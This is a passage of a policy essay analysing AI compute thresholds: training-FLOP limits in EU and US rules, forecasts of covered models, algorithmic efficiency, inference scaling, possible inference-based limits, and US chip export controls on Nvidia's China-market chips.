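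Hooker considered the link between compute and risk too uncertain to base policy on. Heim and Koessler concede much of this and disagree with her mainly about what it means for policy. They propose using compute as a first filter, for which a loose link is good enough.

The models on either side of the EU threshold suggest that training compute is only loosely linked to risk. Epoch's list of 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP includes Sora and two versions of Veo, which generate video, and several chatbots that newer ones have long surpassed. Erben and colleagues think that the threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The threshold could also miss a dangerous model. ESM3, a model of proteins, falls below it, and any danger from such a model would come from what it can do in biology, which is hard to judge from a general measure of size.

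### Developers can measure compute before release

Large training runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully. Erben and colleagues think that one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, a developer typically knows that the model will pass the threshold. The compute is also fairly easy to estimate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the usual formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Estimates from hardware records and from the formula usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two.

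Outsiders are much less able to determine a model's training compute. Epoch has "high-precision" estimates for only nine of its 33 models, and it found another 22 that it believes are below 10²⁵ but that could be above it. Heim and Koessler expected companies that rent out chips to help check developers' figures. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that none of the existing rules has set up an independent technical way to confirm them. Without one, the premise depends mostly on regulators trusting what developers report.

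### Few developers pass the threshold

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by arguing that only a few companies could do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. It adds that the threshold was meant to rise over time to keep this true.

By mid-2025, the 33 models on Epoch's list at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold came from 12 developers, including Saudi Aramco and Huawei. None of these was a small firm, but 12 was already more than the "handful of companies" the Commission had in mind. The chips needed for a training run of a given size also keep getting cheaper. Chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the cost of those chips falls by about half in that time.

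### More models every year

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch's figures as of November 2026. A fixed compute threshold therefore falls further below the largest models each year, and more models exceed it.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They projected the total compute that developers would spend on training, divided it among large and small runs in proportions based on past models, and counted the simulated models above each threshold. Their median forecasts, counting every model up to the date shown, were:

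| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 | 81 |

The forecast is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028. By the median estimates, about half of the models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ would by then also be above the American threshold of 10²⁶, so raising the threshold from the first to the second would not keep the number of covered models small for long.

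Epoch's last itemised list, from mid-2025, is the best available check on the lower threshold. It includes 33 models, and developers announced about two more each month during 2024. At that pace, the total would reach 69 by the end of 2026, not far below the forecast of 77.

Newer reported counts are less useful. In spring 2026, some reports put the total at 12, while the vendor blog Tech Jacks Solutions gave more than 30 and attributed the figure to a May update from Epoch. A running total can't fall from 33 to 12 unless someone changes what it includes, and "more than 30" adds nothing to what Epoch had published a year earlier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months. That expectation fits the forecast, but it doesn't show how many models had already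 passed the threshold.

Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80. Epoch counts a model and its later refinements once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one. A regulator that treated each released version separately would have more cases to handle.

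### More capability below the threshold

Systems below a fixed compute threshold also become more capable each year, because better data, model designs and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress or algorithmic efficiency. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

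If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

For *r* = 3 this is 2.1 years, and for *r* = 60 it is 0.56 years. At the low rate, a developer could therefore match a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP about two years later, using only 10²⁴ FLOP. At the high rate, it could do so after about seven months.

After three years at the low rate, the requirement falls from 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a little more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. After three years at the high rate, it falls to 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single A100 chip running at top speed could perform in about 41 hours. It is hard to believe that anyone could train a model like GPT-4 that way, so the high rate probably doesn't hold for years on end or for every kind of ability. Better estimates are hard to get because experiments at the scale of the largest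 models are, in the words of Erben and colleagues, "prohibitively expensive".

Some capable models were already below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than that. They were well ahead of GPT-4, which is above the threshold, in mathematics and programming. A fixed threshold can therefore include a weaker model and leave out a stronger one, and raising or lowering it cannot correct both errors.

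Heim and Koessler's expectation of gradual drift is a fair description if efficiency improves threefold a year, but Hooker's warning of rapid obsolescence is closer to the truth if it improves 60-fold. The rate also determines which kind of drift is stronger. Frontier compute is growing fivefold a year. If efficiency improves more slowly than that, the compute used for the largest models moves further above what a given level of ability requires, and the growing list of covered models is the more obvious problem. If efficiency improves faster, the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling faster than the frontier is rising.

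How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators see new abilities when they first appear. The first model to have an ability is usually one of the largest, so the threshold still largely serves that purpose if smaller models catch up later. But if the purpose is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to keep falling, and it will bring in many older, harmless models.

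### A threshold that moves with the frontier

One response to the growing list of covered models is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put the threshold at a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵. Only six of the 25 models with a compute figure in Epoch's 2025 list reach that level. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer count as large. If the largest run grew fivefold every year, a record-setting model would fall below the threshold after about 17 months.

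This suits the EU's purpose better than a fixed number does. The Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it then presumes that a model has them if it exceeds a number chosen in 2023. Somebody who released a copy of GPT-4 today would have to argue that it was an exception, even though almost anyone in the field could see that it was no longer among the best.

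A relative threshold has its own problems. Developers planning a run could not be sure which duties would apply, because a competitor might finish a larger one first. The leading company could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose about its compute. Erben and colleagues, who raise both problems, suggest using the general growth trend instead of a single record run, or reviewing the threshold twice a year. As a first step, they would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change.

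A more serious problem is that a relative threshold ignores how dangerous a model is. If models of a certain ability can help somebody build a biological weapon, they can still do so after larger models appear, but the rule would stop covering them. A relative threshold also doesn't solve the efficiency problem, because it still ranks models by compute. It is a sensible way for a small team of officials to choose which models to examine this year, but it is poorly suited to deciding which models nobody should be allowed to build.

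### When the number decides what is forbidden

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, wants an international agreement to halt the development of more capable systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in its proposal with those in others. MIRI's has three:

- Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need a licence or monitoring.
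- Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP.
- Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

Under these limits, OpenAI could have trained GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, under supervision. GPT-4 would have been banned, at 21 times the threshold. The separate limit on post-training makes sense because a developer that starts from a capable model benefits from all the compute already spent on it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. MIRI's post-training limit is far stricter than the EU's fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for companies that modify a systemic-risk model.

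Other advocates of a ban put the ceiling much higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and Aguirre each propose 10²⁷ and would regulate runs from 10²⁵ upwards. The strictest and loosest ceilings thus differ by a factor of a thousand, and a training run the size of Grok-3's would be a crime under one agreement but allowed with a licence under another.

Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so that the heaviest burdens fall on the fewest models. MIRI's proposal does the reverse, with a ban that begins at a hundredth of the level at which American states require safety paperwork. They disagree about whether it is worse to ban harmless models or to miss dangerous ones. If the danger is human extinction, banning many harmless models may be justified if it catches every dangerous one. Barnett, who works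 at MIRI, argues for caution because nobody may be able to tell when AI has passed the point at which governments can still restrain it. Someone who thinks that danger is much lower will worry more about the useful models that nobody would be allowed to train.

Gains in training efficiency weaken a ban more than a reporting rule, because no official reviews the models below the ban's threshold. MIRI's proposal would also regulate clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of top speed, 16 of these chips need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, five years for 10²⁴ and fifty years for 10²⁵. So when the agreement starts, nobody could use such a small cluster to train a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP. After two tenfold gains in efficiency, a model with the same ability would need 10²³ FLOP, or six months on those 16 chips. Those gains would take about four years at the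 low rate Barnett cites and a little over one year at the high rate.

Governments could respond by lowering the ban's threshold and monitoring ever smaller clusters, but Barnett expects this to become unworkable eventually, for instance if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. The regime Barnett describes would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments could enforce this restriction by keeping track of the relatively few people able to do such research and interviewing them regularly about their work. These interviews would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

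## Computing done by running a model

A training threshold does not count the computing a model does when people use it. This mattered little when models used about the same small amount of computing on every question. Since OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, however, developers have sold models that give better answers when they run for longer, which means the same weights can perform at several levels of ability. Researchers call this inference scaling. A model below every legal threshold might match one well above them if it used enough computing on each answer.

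### How more computing produces better answers

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so it can do more computing on a problem only by producing more tokens. Reasoning models such as o1 write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets them split a problem into parts, catch mistakes and drop an approach that fails. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that a similar model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to score as well on three tests of science and mathematics.

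Another method is to put the same question to the model many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. But the method also requires picking out an attempt that worked. A computer can do this for a formal proof by checking it, or for a program by running it against a set of tests. There is no equally reliable check for a legal argument or a business plan, so choosing the best answer may be as hard as solving the problem.

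Models also work as agents. A program gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model chooses, such as running code or searching the web, and returns the result so that the model can choose again. *The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, notes that one task can take hundreds of calls to the model, each with its own long chain of thought. Several copies of a model can also divide a job or check one another's work.

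The benefit varies widely by task. It tends to be largest where a computer can check the answer and where a person would need to work methodically for a long time. Extra pre-training, by contrast, increases the computing needed for every answer, including the easy ones.

### Ord's argument about users

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, set out how inference scaling could defeat training thresholds in an essay from early 2025, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers might spend the extra computing on answering users or on making the next model, and the essay treats these cases separately. The argument about users has five steps:

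1. A training threshold works only if training compute largely settles what a model can do.
2. Extra inference also raises performance. Multiplying it by ten often helps as much as multiplying pre-training by three to ten.
3. Users can save the extra inference for a few important tasks, so even a 100,000-fold increase may be affordable.
4. Developers keep finding ways to use more inference before it stops helping.
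5. A model below the threshold can therefore perform like one above it.

Ord turns the second step into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷ (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model trained with a hundredth of that amount would perform like one trained with about six times the threshold.

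The third step is sound. A developer could let a model generate trillions of tokens on a single question, as many as it trained on, without adding much to the total compute used for that model. Even doubling the inference on every question would add a noticeable amount. Heavy inference on a few questions is also the worrying case, because someone who wants help with a chemical weapon needs only a small number of very good answers.

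The fourth step is the weakest. Ord accepts that many techniques reach a plateau that more inference can't lift, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research. The essay's evidence that developers are raising it quickly is that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show that any one model can make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

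*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), a report published in October by the research centre GovAI, describes inference scaling as complicating the strategy of compute thresholds, where the essay had described it as "breaking" the strategy. The report argues that models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones with the most training compute. This supports using a threshold to show regulators which models are the most capable, but not to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, since a smaller model with more inference may have it too.

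### What the test scores show

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla used public data to test the argument about users, as part of a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed ban depends on training thresholds. The test scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and the training compute figures are mostly Epoch AI's estimates. The main analysis uses four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, very hard academic questions, and reasoning about long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

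On all four tests, scores rise with the number of tokens and then level off. The same happens when the models are grouped by the half-year of their release. Newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests their scores level off at a larger number, but the gain from each extra token shows no steady trend from group to group.

This is weaker evidence for a plateau than it looks. Each curve joins the best results of different models, so it doesn't show how one model's score changes as its budget grows. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, which flattens any curve near the top. The analysis also omits repeated sampling with selection, the obvious method for a determined user whose problem has a checkable answer. Ruiloba Portilla lists this method as a subject for further study.

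The data shows how much extra inference is needed to make up for less training. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. These totals are for a whole run of the test, which has 198 questions. If each run went through them once, the averages were about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question.

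Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, or 25 times as many tokens. The token counts themselves give a lower price:

log₁₀(1,600,000 ÷ 111,300) ≈ 1.2,

or about 14 times as many. Either figure is within the range of one to two that Epoch AI's Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023. And 1.4 is exactly what Ord's rule of thumb implies, since 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4. So the analysis supports Ord's exchange rate and disagrees only about how far a user can go on exchanging.

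The extra inference needed to make up for less training is probably smaller in FLOP than in tokens, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and does less arithmetic per token. Under the standard training recipe, a tenfold cut in training compute goes with roughly a threefold cut in parameters. Using 14 times the tokens would then take only four or five times the inference compute, and using 25 times the tokens would take about eight times.

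Comparing models of different ages is also difficult because the ones with more training compute are often newer and may be better for other reasons. Two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day avoid this problem. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nine times as much as gpt-oss-20b. The two take nearly the same amount of computing to run, with 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion active parameters. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one, so longer reasoning widened the gap. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more from them.

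These ratios are rough because each model's slope is based on two settings, low and high reasoning effort. But the larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests, which suggests that on the hardest problems, inference is a poor substitute for training. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the substitution is most effective on hard tasks, but the slopes suggest the opposite. MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the smaller of these two models and forbid the larger. On SciCode, at least, someone limited to the smaller model could not have matched the larger one just by letting it think for longer.

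On this evidence, a user can make up for about one order of magnitude less training by using more computing to run the model, at an affordable price. The data do not support the three orders of magnitude in Ord's example. A legislature that wanted a safety margin could set its threshold ten times lower, but the rule would then cover many more models, most of which nobody would run this way.

Ord suggests a narrower version, in which the law would keep its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models further trained to use high inference. At the exchange rates above, a model at the lower threshold would need 200 to 600 times as many tokens to match one at the higher threshold, if its scores didn't level off first, so 10²⁴ looks cautious. Ord worries that two tiers would blur a clear line. A more practical problem is that developers now give this training to most of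 their capable models, so the lower threshold would soon be the only one that mattered.

### Inference inside the lab

In Ord's other argument, a developer uses inference to build its next model. The developer gives an existing model a great deal of inference so that it produces better work than it normally could, then trains a new model to produce work of that quality directly, without the long reasoning. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model, which starts from a higher level. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

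Training a model on results produced by running it has worked very well at least once. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, started with only the rules of the game. It searched ahead for each move by calling its own network thousands of times. After it had played 25,000 games against itself, the network was trained to predict what the search had found. DeepMind repeated this more than a thousand times. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players, and the network played at about the level of a professional even without search.

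Most of what people want from a language model has no exact score, unlike a game of Go. Mathematics and programming come closest, because a computer can check the results. Forethought also describes a version for other subjects, in which a model writes many essays, edits them repeatedly and keeps the best for training, but there the model must judge quality itself. Ord says the process could fail for language models by levelling off quickly, needing ever larger models, or taking too long at each step. The later report adds that nobody had yet seen a lab make it work and that this "should give pause".

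A rule can count inference that produces training data, as the European Commission's guidelines mostly do, so the developer's total rises with each round. Ord accepts that the total would pass the EU threshold, but he reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the developer places the model on the EU market. A company could go through many rounds, use the resulting models only internally, and leave governments with an out-of-date idea of what the best models can do. Even with all this compute counted, the total is a less reliable guide to capability if a FLOP spent on excellent data adds more ability than a FLOP spent on ordinary pre-training.

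The evidence that this is happening is indirect. According to the GovAI report, OpenAI reportedly used many runs of o1 to make training data for o3, and xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Neither example shows the full loop, in which each new model produces the training data for the next. Ruiloba Portilla identified two conditions under which the loop would take little compute.

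Researchers have worked out which combination of parameters and training tokens gives the best result for a given amount of training compute. Developers increasingly choose fewer parameters and more tokens than this, because a smaller model costs less to run. One analysis fitted a trend in which the size of models, relative to the optimal size for their training compute, halves about every 15 months.

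The other is price. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index, and Ruiloba Portilla tracked the lowest cost of running the whole index with a model that reached a given score. The median estimate is that this cost fell 73-fold a year, but the figure is very uncertain. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold, mainly because the first reasoning model, o1, was so expensive, and leaving out the score level that o1 distorts gives 27-fold.

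Even the lowest of these rates matters for both of Ord's arguments. If a smaller model needs 25 times the tokens to match a larger one, a 73-fold annual fall cancels the extra cost in about nine months, and a 27-fold annual fall cancels it in about a year. But the two trends are weak evidence that labs are running the loop, because a company with a billion customers would want small, cheap models whether or not it used them to write training data.

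Labs also use inference to run coding agents, which neither argument covers. An agent that writes better training software improves the next model without producing any data for it. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. That pace cannot last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. The Commission lets developers leave out computing that helped only because the staff learned something, and it is unclear whether an agent's work on training software falls under that exception.

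Thresholds that count only training compute could omit a large share of the computing AI companies do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the rest for research and development. In 2024 research and development took a larger share, but most of that compute went to experiments and other work, not to the final training runs that thresholds were designed to measure.

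### What existing rules leave out

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code, and found that all three attach duties to training and none to inference. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the survey leaves out, also have thresholds that count only training. The EU comes closest to an exception. As Ord points out, its code of practice asks developers of the largest models to consider inference when they assess risk. That affects what a developer must do once the law covers its model, but not which models the law covers.

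The wording of Article 51 of the AI Act leaves little room to count computing beyond training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thought that the phrase about compute used for training would miss the source of a reasoning model's ability unless it was stretched "quite far". The Commission has since stretched it to include reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason, but it still excludes the computing a model does when it reasons about a customer's question. Caputo also notes that the Act regulates "models", while more of the risk may now come from systems and agents built around them.

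*The Inference Gap* divides the problem into three:

- **Threshold decoupling**: developers can combine a model below the threshold with a lot of inference and reach the frontier without the stricter duties.
- **Evaluation staleness**: a safety test at one inference budget may not show what the model can do at a larger one.
- **Reasoning opacity**: some developers hide the chain of thought, and where it is visible, it may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

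The main example of decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the reported performance of o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently, which was already a problem for fixed thresholds. The example doesn't show that inference made the difference, because o1 also reasons at length.

Caparelli Piochi proposes a remedy for each gap. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, test dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep the full chain of thought for high-risk uses so that auditors can read it. All three would add duties for developers the law already covers. To cover a model because of how people run it, a government would need an inference threshold and would have to decide what to count.

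### What an inference rule could count

Training compute is a convenient measure because each model has, in principle, one total, whereas inference compute has no natural boundary. Forethought explains the difference by observing that existing thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A rule could set its limit per token, answer, task or customer, or for everything a model does after release. The table applies the rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the earlier example, a model with 1.5 × 10¹¹ active parameters. The figure for Meta is the 60 trillion tokens its staff used in one month, reported in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The other figures are illustrative.

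| Unit | Example | Tokens | FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Any token | 1 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 33 trillion times smaller |
| Answer | Short reply | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 33 billion times smaller |
| Answer | Extremely long reasoning | 1.6 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 20 million times smaller |
| Task | Agent making 500 calls of 20,000 tokens | 10 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 million times smaller |
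| Customer | Meta's staff for a month | 60 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 times larger |
| Whole deployment | A billion short replies a day for a year | 365 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11 times larger |

No single threshold could work for running a model as 10²⁵ operations does for training. A dangerous answer or task would take less than a millionth of that computing, and the totals that do reach 10²⁵ do so because many people use the model. *The Inference Gap* warns that an agent's inference can use far more computing than its model's training did, but this is true only of many tasks added together. It would take more than a million tasks like the one in the table to match the training of DeepSeek-R1.

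**Tokens.** A limit on compute per token would effectively limit the number of active parameters, so it would cover a large model doing a trivial task but not a small model reasoning for hours. Tokens are also hard to add up because they take different amounts of arithmetic. One token from the model in the table takes about 40 times as much as one from gpt-oss-20b. The amount also grows within an answer, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. If the model has 100 layers, each with 100 attention heads (the units that make these comparisons), then by Epoch AI's formula the comparisons for each new token take as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 60,000 tokens. Over a single answer of 1.6 million tokens, they would add about 13 times the 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in the table, bringing the total to about 7 × 10¹⁸, unless the developer had found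 a way to compare tokens with less arithmetic.

Counting FLOP instead of tokens would fix this, but it would not measure how much work the chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated in November 2026 that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The two grew at different rates because running a model depends on other features of a chip as well as its speed.

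**Answers.** A provider can easily cap the length of an answer, and many already let customers choose how long a model thinks. The cap would catch very long reasoning but miss both of the other ways to use extra inference. A user could request 50 answers of 32,000 tokens each and keep the best, instead of requesting one answer of 1.6 million tokens. This would also be faster. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed that users will accept, the single answer would take nearly 13 hours, while the 50 shorter ones could run in parallel and finish in about 15 minutes.

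**Tasks.** The total computing for a task would include repeated attempts and everything an agent or team of agents did, so it is the closest match to Ord's concern. But the provider receives separate requests and has to work out which belong together. To do that reliably, it would have to keep and read what customers write, including companies' source code and people's medical questions. A user could still avoid the limit by spreading the work over several accounts or providers.

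The size of a task also does not separate dangerous work from ordinary work. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7, or three times the length of the extreme answer in the table. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3, working without human input, built attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An engineer at Apple's limit would spend that much in under four days, so a cap low enough to stop those attacks would also stop a lot of normal programming.

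Providers already meter each customer's use for billing, so they could limit that use with little new machinery and without reading anyone's messages. They would have to know who their customers were, however, or one person could get around the limit by opening many accounts. The limit would affect large employers first. Meta's 85,000 staff would count as one customer if they all bought through the company, as would a firm that resells access to thousands of people unknown to the original provider. A limit high enough for Meta would be far too high to stop a lone attacker with a budget of $1,000.

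**Whole deployments.** The developer of a closed-weight model knows how many tokens it has served in total, and publishing that figure would reveal nothing about individual users. In the running example, inference has used as much compute as pre-training (9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) after 3 × 10¹³ tokens. A service giving a billion short replies a day would reach that total in 30 days. Google says it handles 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, a rate that would reach it in about seven hours. The total is a fair measure of how many people a fault in the model would affect, but it is useless as a measure of capability. A threshold based on it would catch a popular translation tool and miss an exceptional model that its developer ran for a dozen people. Such a threshold would also go out of date faster than one based on training compute. Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens in use grows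 about tenfold a year, twice as fast as the compute behind the largest models.

Choosing a unit is a bigger obstacle to such rules than the technology. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that for 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. But Ansari assessed only whether the technology exists, and a billing meter that works well for honest customers may not be good enough for a regulator.

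All five units also depend on a provider that can count them, and nobody counts when users run an open-weight model on their own machines. Caparelli Piochi accepts that a developer can't enforce a declared budget there and would ask only for a statement in the model's documentation. The work would also be hard to notice. The arithmetic for the 1.6-million-token answer, including the comparisons between tokens, would take one Nvidia H100 chip about five hours at 40 per cent of its top speed, although moving data through the chip's memory would make the real time longer. Unlike a large training run, inference can easily be split among small sites, so a regulator watching the biggest data centres could miss it. Governments that want to limit inference on private hardware have so far had to rely on limiting who can obtain the chips.

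## Limits on what a chip can do

American export rules identify restricted chips by a few numbers that anyone can work out from a data sheet, so exporters can check a chip against the limits before selling it, and designers can do so before building it. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designed new products for China after the rules of 2022 and again after those of 2023. Each time, it reduced the specifications the rule measured and kept or improved the rest.

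### The 2022 limits and the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that met two thresholds. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Links matter because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and chips with slow links spend more time waiting.

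Nvidia's A100 narrowly reached both limits, with a speed figure of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s. Since the rule applied only to chips that reached both, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either figure. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s. Nvidia then slowed the links on the A100's successor, the H100, and sold it as the H800. Chinese companies could buy the H800 because its links were slower, even though it had about three times the arithmetic speed of the restricted A100.

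The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2023 that chips its export limits did not cover could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". By then Nvidia's H800, one of those chips, had been on sale for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and a later Nvidia chip, the H20.

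### Total processing performance and performance density

The rule of October 2023 dropped link speed and used two other measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation
- Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The 2022 rule used nearly the same product, but companies complained that there were several ways to calculate it, and BIS agreed to define it more exactly. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the exporter calculates TPP for every bit length the chip supports and takes the highest result. The exporter must use the chip's speed on dense matrices, for which the chip performs every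 multiplication. Nvidia also advertises a speed for matrices in which the chip can skip half the entries, and using that speed would double the H100's TPP.

The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of 814 mm²:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H200 has the same processor with faster memory, so both of its figures are the same.

The chip limits are in entry 3A090 of the US list of controlled goods. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 version read as follows.

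| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required, usually refused |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required, usually refused |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

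The density limit is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. If a company divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, under the limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a would cover it. If the company divided the design into ten, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall below every limit. It could not then sell the ten together on one circuit board, because the exporter must add up everything on the board, as CSET explains. A buyer could still connect ten separate boards, but communication would be slower and the buyer would need extra equipment.

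A designer could also try to lower a chip's density by adding area. The rule counts only the area of processor dies made with modern, non-planar transistors, generally those of the 16-nanometre generation or later, so cheap older silicon and the memory stacks packaged beside the processor don't count. But all of a modern die counts, including parts that do little arithmetic.

Density also serves as a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. CSET thinks that officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 without restricting discontinued data-centre chips or ordinary gaming chips. The density limit leaves out old chips because their density is low. For gaming chips, BIS added an exemption based on purpose. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres is free of the 3A090 limits if its TPP is below 4,800. Officials look at the chip's features and the maker's publicity, so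 two chips with the same numbers can have a different legal status because they are advertised differently. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded 4,800 and needed a notification before it could go to China.

### The H20

The 2023 limits covered both the A800 and the H800, whose arithmetic Nvidia had left intact. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, kept the 814 mm² die but performed only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

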